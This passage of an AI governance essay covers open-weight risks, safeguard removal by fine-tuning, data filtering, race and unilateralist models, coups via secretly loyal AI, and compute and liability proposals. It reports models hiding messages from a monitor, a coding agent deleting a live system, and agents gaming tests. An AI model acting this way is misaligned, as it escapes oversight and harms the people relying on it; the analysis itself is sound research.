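The developer also can't see how people use downloaded copies, so it can't spot a user who asks many suspicious questions, close their account or help the police trace an attack. And it can't make users keep the hidden marks that identify text and images as AI-generated.

Users can remove an open model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. One person can do this and share the result, so later users need neither the skill nor the data. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless material. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before release, because they can't rely on monitoring or restricted access afterwards. They also point out that running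 and retraining the largest models takes expertise and a lot of hardware, so the main concern with these models is well-resourced attackers.

Their framework doesn't cover loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That describes the evidence fairly, but open release is still a concern because if thousands of people run the same agent on their own computers and it misbehaves, each of them has to notice the problem and choose to stop it.

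### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Safeguards added after the main training are easy to undo because the model still has the underlying knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from gaining that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models and, for some of them, removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

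The filter O'Brien and colleagues used had two stages. A simple program first picked out documents with at least two terms from a word list. A small language model then checked whether those documents were really about the unwanted subject, which kept useful biology documents that the word list alone would have removed. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, they used only the word list and removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training.

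The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly disabled a safeguard added after training.

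This protection doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it, as they might use search results. Adding a second safeguard made the passage harder to use, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The models were also small and weak for their time, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Filtering seems less useful against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing abuse.

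O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in computing. The cost of the text may be a bigger obstacle. The documents and tests O'Brien and colleagues used cost their creators over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to collect. But an attacker who has the right data can remove the safeguard cheaply and share the modified model.

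Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but it varied greatly between viruses. For the family that includes influenza, filtering hardly affected predictions about mutations. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for about $80 or less, even in the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

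Active suppression may last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training, which makes a model better at predicting text, with steps that made it worse at predicting text on a chosen subject, in this case medical research. They also removed medical research from the ordinary training data. Their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to regain the knowledge as a model protected by data filtering alone. If a similar multiple applied to the $50 run, the cost would rise to about $1,000. That might discourage a casual user, but not a government or an organised group. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to tampering among the field's unsolved problems, along with testing models under realistic attacks and monitoring their use after release.

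### How far behind open models are

Keeping a dangerous model closed protects people only until someone publishes a model with the same abilities. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to be six to twelve months behind closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI now estimates a lag of about four months, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show exactly how fast the gap has closed. But they suggest that a company that keeps a dangerous model closed should expect its abilities to become widely available within a year, unless developers of open models decide to withhold them.

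Most open models still come from organisations that can afford a large data centre. Training over the internet could change this by letting many owners combine their computers, but ordinary connections are slow. A model with ten billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the computers exchange a full update after every step, they spend only 6% of their time training. If they exchange updates every 100 steps, this rises to 86%, though the copies of the model may drift apart between exchanges.

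Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on computers across three continents. Covenant-72B, trained in 2026, had 72 billion parameters and took roughly eight times as much computing. Both are small compared with the leading models. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest ordinary runs. The amount they used was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for ordinary runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and internet training would catch up in about five years. Epoch considered this technically possible, but it would require an enormous amount of hardware.

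Even projects that share their weights and computers usually depend on a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration in the chip market. In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading chip maker, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, one of the main sites for finding open models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised to leave the site open, and it can't delete models that people have already downloaded. But the same company would own the site and supply much of the hardware for open models.

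### When defenders gain from wide access

Both attackers and defenders can use a model that finds software flaws, but an attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a repair and install it. The length of time that people are exposed is

exposure = (t_D + r) − t_A,

where t_A is the day attackers first have the ability, t_D is the day defenders first have it, and r is the number of days defenders need for the repair. If the result is negative, the repair is ready before the attack and the exposure is zero.

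Suppose the maker of a clinic's software needs 30 days to correct a flaw, and the clinic needs another 60 to install the new version, so r is 90. If everyone receives the model on the same day, the clinic is exposed for 90 days. If the maker gets a closed model 120 days before attackers get an open one, the clinic is protected 30 days before the open release. AISI's estimate of four to seven months suggests that a head start of this length is realistic, but only for defenders who can use the closed model. A small software maker without access would have to wait for the open release, and its customers would be exposed for 90 days.

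Keeping a model closed can also harm defenders if attackers don't need the release. If a foreign intelligence service has already had a similar model for 200 days, the clinic will be exposed for a total of 290 days even if its software maker gets access today. Each month of delay in giving the maker access adds a month of exposure. Wide access therefore helps defence most when attackers already have the ability, when there are too many defenders to invite individually, and when defenders can make repairs quickly. It helps attackers most when the release itself gives them the ability and repairs are slow. Some clinics will never install the repair, and an attacker can succeed by finding just one of them.

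Biology looks worse for defenders on this measure. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months to go from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval, and most people waited longer for a dose. That is longer than the current lag between closed and open models, so even defenders with early access might not be ready in time. They would also need to know which virus to prepare for. Strong defences against hackers wouldn't protect people from infection.

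Defences that work against many threats avoid part of the problem. An air filter can remove a virus that nobody has identified, so people who already have one don't have to wait for a fix. This is the best argument for d/acc's emphasis on building defences early, but filters only protect people once someone has paid for and installed them. AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, before people had built enough of these defences. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay. In his second, he supported liability rules and, if those weren't enough, a way to pause large-scale AI hardware. He described both as temporary because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

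## How the number of developers changes the risk

If Buterin is right that a laptop will one day do the work of a supercomputer, many people will be able to build dangerous systems. Each of them could cause a catastrophe, but could also help defend against one.

### Counting the chances of failure

Suppose that each of n developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophic failure, that their failures are independent, and that nobody can contain one. The chance of at least one failure is

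1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, each developer's chance of causing an uncontained failure, is 2%, the chance of at least one such failure is 9.6% with five developers and 33% with twenty. If the other developers use their own systems to contain nine failures in ten, p falls to 0.2%, and the chance with twenty developers falls to 3.9%.

That is still nearly twice the 2% risk from a single developer with no one to contain its failures. Twenty developers are safer than one only if they contain more than about 95% of failures, and five only if they contain more than about 80%. When p is small, the break-even share is roughly 1 − 1/n, so developers must contain a larger share of failures as their number grows.

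In the model, each developer's chance of failure (p) is fixed, but it could change with the number of developers (n). Twenty developers who shared their safety research might each be more careful than five secretive ones. If p were 2% for each of the five, the twenty would need to cut it to about 0.5% to match the five's total risk. If competition instead raised p to 4%, the chance of at least one failure among the twenty would be 56%.

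Failures may not be independent either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among similar systems as a risk. If all twenty developers used the same flawed training method and their systems always failed together, the chance of a failure would be only 2%, but nobody would have a working system to contain it. If the systems failed independently, a failure would be far more likely, but in about four out of five such cases only one system would fail.

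### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry could make each developer less careful. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

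A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster, but only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

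s = μ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the disaster it might cause as the winner. Reducing enmity can make up for this. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 take the same precautions as two with an enmity of 1.

The model has two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where all teams know each other's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas, when enmity is 0.5. When μ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 5, differences in capability matter five times as much.

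| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When all teams know each other's capability, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The average gap between first and second place is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have, so the gap shrinks from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. If capability matters enough, adding teams then makes a disaster less likely, because a weak team is less likely to win.

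In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers' real situation was close to the first row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with their new models, which puts their situation closer to the last row, where adding teams increases the risk at both values of μ.

The model leaves out regulation and agreements between teams, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's six-week delay show that leading developers sometimes slow down despite rivals, though a few weeks' delay may matter little if those rivals are further behind than that. The model also leaves out what the losing teams do next. If they went on to build their own systems, the risk of repeated failures would add to the risk from the race.

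### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can cause harm even if they all mean well and feel no rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning parties, any one of which could take an action that affects them all. If each follows its own judgment, the action will happen more often than is best for the group. The party that acts tends to be the one with the highest estimate of the action's value, and that estimate is likely to be too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

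Suppose that several developers each hold a model and are deciding whether to publish its weights, which they could never recall. Publication would do one unit of net harm. Each developer's estimate of its value is right on average, but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly judge publication beneficial about 16% of the time. At least one developer would make this mistake 58% of the time if there were five, and 97% if there were twenty.

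A majority vote among the five developers would approve the harmful release only 3% of the time. It would approve a release with one unit of net benefit 97% of the time, compared with 42% if all five had to agree. However, voting helps much less if the developers share a mistaken belief, and it works only if the losing side accepts the result.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages anyone from acting alone when others in the group disagree. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that even its proposers concede the historical record doesn't clearly support this principle. A rule of deferring to colleagues would also keep an employee from revealing a dangerous secret project.

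When any one member of a group can block an action, as OpenAI's senior leaders can with training runs, the same problem can make the group too cautious, because the most worried member decides. Some unnecessary stops may be worth accepting when going ahead could be irreversible.

### Seizing power with AI

A single developer would avoid races with rivals and the unilateralist's curse, but whoever controlled that developer might be able to seize a country. Buterin's worry about a tiny elite applies here because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise stop a coup by refusing to take part.

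Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The project could keep its best systems to itself because no competitor would pressure it to sell them. Its leaders could also more easily make its systems secretly loyal to particular people, because fewer outside experts could detect this. And the project would probably work so closely with the US government that the two could no longer check each other.

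Alignment research can't solve this by itself, because a system with a secret loyalty does what somebody intended. It could behave well in every test until that person gave the order. Anyone who attempted such a coup would also have to give machines real power and couldn't easily use people to supervise them. A misaligned system might then take control for itself.

Suppose the head of each project has a 1% chance of attempting a coup, which succeeds if nobody stops it. With one project and no rivals to stop it, the risk of a successful coup is 1%. With five projects, the chance that at least one head attempts a coup rises to 4.9%, but if the others stop nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful coup falls to about 0.5%. Rivals might stop coups more reliably than accidents, because a coup threatens them directly and they would have comparable systems.

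Having several projects could reduce the risk only if none was far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would happen if AI started to improve itself very quickly. The first project to build AGI might then become, in effect, a world government without anyone having planned it. Karnofsky similarly told Tallinn that a day's lead might be enough. In that case, starting with five projects would give little protection.

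### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western efforts to build AGI into one project. This would remove competition between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still race each other. Regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety in ways the race model can't represent. Companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may also prefer safer systems, if they can tell which are safer.

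Merging the West's AI projects into one might increase its lead over China by combining their computers. A longer lead would give the project more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas could also slow the single project. And a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

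A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on protecting them. In the earlier example, five companies that each had a 5% annual risk of a leak had a 72% chance of at least one leak within five years. A single project with the same annual risk would have a 23% chance over those five years. But it would also be a more attractive target, and it would lose this advantage if stronger attacks raised its annual risk to about 23%. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

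Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that merging developers into a single project would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but the project might later ignore that rule, whereas companies with rivals have to keep offering good access to keep their customers. The conclusion depends partly on Forethought's estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought this risk was much higher, and expected a single project to reduce it, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

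Forethought also thinks the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement would be larger than the gap between the two arrangements. It suggests some ways to combine them. A central project could do only the main training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Separate companies could have to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Or a rule could require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. That would limit its lead but give more people a chance to misuse or leak the weights.

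Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project run by several governments. Its members would have reasons to watch one another, which might reduce the danger of a coup, but they would also have to agree on when to stop.

### Failures between agents

Even if every developer makes its own agents safe, the agents can cause harm when they interact. Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that should compete can collude.

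Miscoordination can happen because agents learned different conventions. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two versions of GPT-3.5 had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned a US rule to move right, the other an Indian rule to move left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2. Developers could largely prevent this by agreeing on standards or letting the agents communicate, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve.

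Agents may still conflict even if each serves its user faithfully, because those users can want different things. The GovSim benchmark tested 15 language models on sharing a fishery, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Once one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more.

In an experiment on collusion, one model had to hide a message in ordinary text for another to read, while an equally capable model checked the text for anything suspicious. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no such ability. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether they would choose to collude.

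Evidence from German petrol stations fits Drexler's argument that collusion is harder with more participants. Many stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, but by only 9% across all markets with more than one station. The algorithms may have learned to keep prices high without anyone programming them to.

All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often today's agents would fail. They also don't show that having more developers always makes such failures more common. More developers may mean more incompatible conventions, but a few developers may supply thousands of similar agents. An agent that meets a near-copy of itself might reason that the other will make the same choice, and so cooperate. This would help prevent conflict, but it would be dangerous if one agent was supposed to report the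 other.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People might also lose control without any coup, war or conspiracy among machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want and pay the taxes that governments depend on. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. If AI did nearly all the work, this dependence would disappear. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

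Spreading ownership could solve part of the problem. If every household owned shares in AI companies, people would have an income without wages, and no small group could keep all the profits. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people can be rich and still lose influence over the economy. Their investments might grow every year while AI systems decide what to produce, which suppliers to use and where to invest next.

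Competition drives this process. Suppose companies run by people grow at 5% a year, while those run by AI grow at 15%. If the AI-run companies start with a tenth of the market, they will have more than half of it after 25 years, even if no human-run company ever changes its policy. The result is the same whether the market contains ten companies or ten thousand. Small owners could vote to keep people in charge, but their company would lose market share to AI-run competitors.

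A monopoly would face less pressure to replace people, but nothing would force it to keep them, and it would concentrate power from the start. Governments could require human decisions everywhere, so that no company gained by dropping them. But companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence the government and public opinion, and countries also compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

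Their argument is a forecast that depends on AI becoming better than people at almost all cognitive work, including judgment, which METR found still lagged behind coding in 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be wrong if the same changes damaged the markets and governments that AI development depends on. Such a breakdown might stop the process, but it would itself be a disaster.

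### Assumptions that favour few or many developers

The case for having few developers is strongest if one developer's failure could be irreversible and the others couldn't contain it in time. It also depends on precautions making a developer fall behind its competitors, and on the first to finish gaining a great deal. Finally, it depends on the people in charge being trustworthy, or on others being able to remove them even after they control the best systems. If that last condition isn't met, reducing the number of developers replaces a risk of accidents with a risk of permanent rule by a few people.

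The case for having many developers holds only if defenders can contain nearly all failures, which depends on how many resources an attack takes. It also requires that no developer gets far ahead of the others and that their systems differ enough not to share the same faults. The case is stronger for people who worry more about an owner abusing AI than about losing control of it, and who expect customers and regulators to reward careful developers. Even then, having many developers would do little to prevent a gradual loss of human influence unless they could all agree to limit how much they hand over to machines.

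## Laws, liability and compute limits that each approach relies on

People who agree to limit what they delegate to machines must first define which machines the limit covers. This is hard with software because a programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by adding a short loop that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues write the core of such a loop in two lines of code. The model itself doesn't change, so the company that trained it can truthfully say it sells only advice.

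Lawmakers could regulate the model, the software around it or the way people use it. Rules for models reach the few companies that train large ones, but they treat a chatbot and an agent alike if both use the same model. Rules for the surrounding software would cover the loop that runs a model repeatedly so it can act as an agent, but anyone can write such a loop at home. Rules for use would cover, for example, a hospital that lets a system act on its own, but by then the dangerous ability already exists.

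### Grading one coding assistant

Suppose a hospital's programmer uses an AI model to fix the software that schedules surgeries. The model could show her a fix and let her decide whether to use it, or it could run in a loop, editing files and running tests until they pass.

Mitchell and colleagues grade systems on five levels by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the middle levels, the model picks between paths, chooses which functions to run, or decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The version that only displays corrections is at the lowest level. The looping version seems to be at the highest, which Mitchell and colleagues call "fully autonomous" and say nobody should build. But they also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined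 constraints", so an assistant working on a sealed copy of the software might not qualify, though the scale doesn't measure how well that copy is sealed.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. It gives ChatGPT-3.5 scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 3, 3, 4 and 3. The two versions of the hospital's assistant would probably score much like these two systems. Separate scores describe the effect of the loop better than a single grade does, because they show that generality stays the same while the other three rise.

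Their efficacy score also depends on where the system acts. A system with an intermediate impact scores 2 in a simulation, 3 if people must carry out its suggestions, and 4 if it acts directly on physical objects. Live software doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because an agent can change it without a person or a robot. This gap is serious for coding assistants. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service.

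MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure behaviour instead. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For one choice among k options, the score is the average value of

ln q − ln(1/k),

where q is the probability that the best goal-based prediction gave to the option the system chose. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or 0.19. If it always does so, the score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

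Suppose the looping assistant repeatedly chooses between two edits, only one of which makes a test pass, and picks that one 95% of the time. It scores about 0.49 per choice for the goal of passing tests, and would score the same if that edit disabled the test. For the version that only writes text, MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring goal-directedness towards the text itself is not very informative, because any system that always gives the same answer to the same question looks perfectly directed towards its own output.

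The score also rises with the number of choices, to a maximum of about 69 for a hundred choices between two options, so a legal limit would have to specify a standard test. MacDermott and colleagues tried the method only on a small simulated grid. The method requires running different strategies in the system's environment, so a regulator couldn't calculate the score from records of ordinary use. A low score may also just mean that nobody measured the right goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measurement is possible.

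"Autonomy" has competing meanings. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, cites a textbook definition under which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. A fixed program that could empty a bank account without human approval would have little autonomy in this sense.

A system's permissions are easier to check than its goals. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, propose that legal duties should begin when an organisation lets a system act without prior human review. The hospital would take on those duties when it let the assistant change the scheduling software without the programmer's approval. This rule can be applied without determining the model's goals, but it is hard to enforce against someone secretly running a downloaded model.

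### Aguirre's limits on AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues that the worst risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and he would regulate that combination. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks without much supervision, so a developer could not avoid the rule just by leaving out the loop.

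| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one, such as AlphaFold | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | National approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within set limits, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
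| Above either computing limit | Banned until an international agreement lifts the limit | Banned on the same terms |

Aguirre describes his plan as a prohibition on full AGI, but only the computing limits are an outright ban. A developer that stayed under those limits could still build a system strong in all three properties if it could guarantee the system's safety. Aguirre expects that companies mostly couldn't guarantee this, and so wouldn't try to build one.

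The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A computer running at the full permitted speed would reach the total limit in about 116 days. In March 2025, Aguirre estimated that leading models were trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training runs kept growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate of fivefold a year, they would go from 10²⁶ FLOP to his limit in about 17 months, so the limit could affect the leading developers by late 2026.

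If a company trains a small model on a larger model's answers, it must add the computing used for the larger model to the small model's total, so it can't escape the limit by copying a large model's abilities into a small one.

Governments would enforce the limits through the chips, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Each chip would hold a secret key and need regular permission to keep working in a large cluster. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its signed replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the inspector.

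Liability would apply sooner, while governments were still building the other measures. Aguirre would make everyone responsible for creating or operating a system strong in all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved carelessness. Liability would also be joint, which partly solves the problem of developers that can't afford to pay for a disaster. If an agent did $100 million of damage and the start-up that built it had only $2 million, victims could recover the other $98 million from the company that supplied the model. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal penalties.

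Developers could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably safe. "Passive" means that the system could do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. Most capable chatbots would fail this test because running them in a loop can make them autonomous. Scientist AI might fail it too, and LawZero would then have to rely on its safety guarantee. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

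### Buterin's liability rules and hardware pause

Buterin would start with liability for users, because they decide what a system does. In *d/acc*, he argues that users who might have to pay for harm would prefer systems that follow their intentions closely, which favours tools over independent agents. Some users are too poor to pay or impossible to identify, so he would also hold companies liable if they develop models or offer them as services.

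He compares this liability to a tax on control. People could build things they don't control, but anyone who kept control would have to use part of it, perhaps 20%, for public purposes. This could encourage a developer to publish a dangerous model's weights, since giving up control might reduce its obligations.

His most unusual proposal would make people liable if an AI system took over their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe. If agents broke into a hospital's badly protected server and used it to attack a power station, the hospital would share the cost of the damage, so it would have a reason to secure the server beforehand. The rule applies whether the attacker used an open or closed model, and it fits d/acc well because it encourages defence in many places. But it would also punish a victim of the attack, and a small hospital could not pay for the damage caused by a blackout.

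If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't keep one company's machines running while stopping another's. Consumer computers would be exempt.

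Chips that had just received their signatures could keep running for almost a week after the bodies decided to stop them. The pause could therefore slow a dangerous period of development, but it would take effect too slowly to stop a cyberattack already under way.

It would also take years to prepare if only new chips had the feature. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year and old chips kept running, new chips would make up 90% of the stock after about 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Replacing or updating the old chips would shorten the wait, but a government that waited for a clear warning before starting would probably be too late.

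### Cheaper training, armies and scattered hardware

Rules based on cost become outdated quickly. Buterin notes that California's proposed SB-1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek's V3 reportedly cost $6 million. Aguirre's limits avoid this problem by counting operations instead of dollars, but better methods achieve more with each operation. He cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If advanced AI followed the same trend, 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve in five years what 10²⁷ does now, and regulators would have to lower the limit a hundredfold to compensate.

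His liability rules have a similar weakness, because developers could claim ordinary liability for models at or below a tenth of the compute limits. At the same rate of progress, a model that small would match one at today's limit after two and a half years. Buterin's pause is less vulnerable because it is short. Better methods would take about two and a half years to offset a 90% cut in computing and five years to offset a 99% cut.

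Armies are harder to restrain. Buterin doubts that liability would deter them, and Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. Aguirre thinks major powers are seldom prevented from developing a technology they strongly want, so his plan needs the United States and China each to decide against building superintelligence. Buterin's shared signatures would make an exemption harder to grant, but an army could buy chips without the feature or try to disable it. Buterin relies on random inspections to prevent this, but armies are especially unlikely to let inspectors in.

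Hardware controls still work on large computers when a model's weights are open, because they don't depend on who owns the model. They don't work on models small enough to run on a home computer. Aguirre would give open models no exemption from safety rules and would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. Buterin argues that holding service companies liable remains useful because the most powerful models will probably be closed. Open models may now be only about four months behind closed ones, so that gap gives people little time to prepare.

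Aguirre's legal limit on total computing applies wherever training takes place, but his stricter chip checks begin only when fast connections link enough chips to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred separate groups of chips, each just below that speed, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months without triggering those checks, if the slow internet connections between them did not slow the training. At Aguirre's 2025 prices, the best chips for this would cost nearly $500 million, so the buyers would be easy to notice. As prices fall, more buyers could afford them. Buterin's feature works inside each chip, so spreading the chips out would not avoid it.

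### Decentralisation with a central pause

Buterin wants to avoid central control, which seems to conflict with a central power to pause. He would limit that power so that the three bodies could not read anyone's work, choose between developers or decide what people build. Aguirre similarly argues that hardware limits are compatible with decentralised development, and that government control of computing is safer than government ownership of the most powerful AI.

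But whoever can stop every large AI computer can also threaten to do so. Under Buterin's rule, any one of the three bodies could stop them by refusing to sign. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year and a 70% chance of refusing when a pause is really needed. If chips require all three signatures, the chance of a needless pause is about 14%, and the chance of a necessary one is about 97%. If any two signatures are enough, the chances fall to 0.7% and 78%. Requiring all three makes sense only if a missed pause would be far worse than a needless one.

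A pause would also hinder defenders, because hospitals and software companies that used AI to find security weaknesses would lose most of their computing power, while an army with unrestricted chips would keep its own. Preparing defences in advance, as d/acc recommends, would reduce this problem.

Decentralised development can therefore coexist with a central pause if its supporters want many independent developers and accept a common emergency brake, but not if they want a guarantee that nobody can ever switch off their systems. That guarantee is part of why open weights appeal to people who distrust governments, and Buterin's exemption for consumer computers partly preserves it.

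### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Regulators have mostly applied existing law to agents. Poultney (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* that four leading regulators held organisations responsible for the autonomous agents they deploy.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, according to official guidance described in Dziennik.pl's *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości. Kto odpowie za błąd?*. Autonomy alone does not make a system high-risk, but an agent can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind start in December 2027. Companies that make the most powerful general models must already consider autonomy and tool use when they assess risks to society. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the law requires these companies to guard against misuse, while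 companies that build agents on their models have only general cybersecurity duties.

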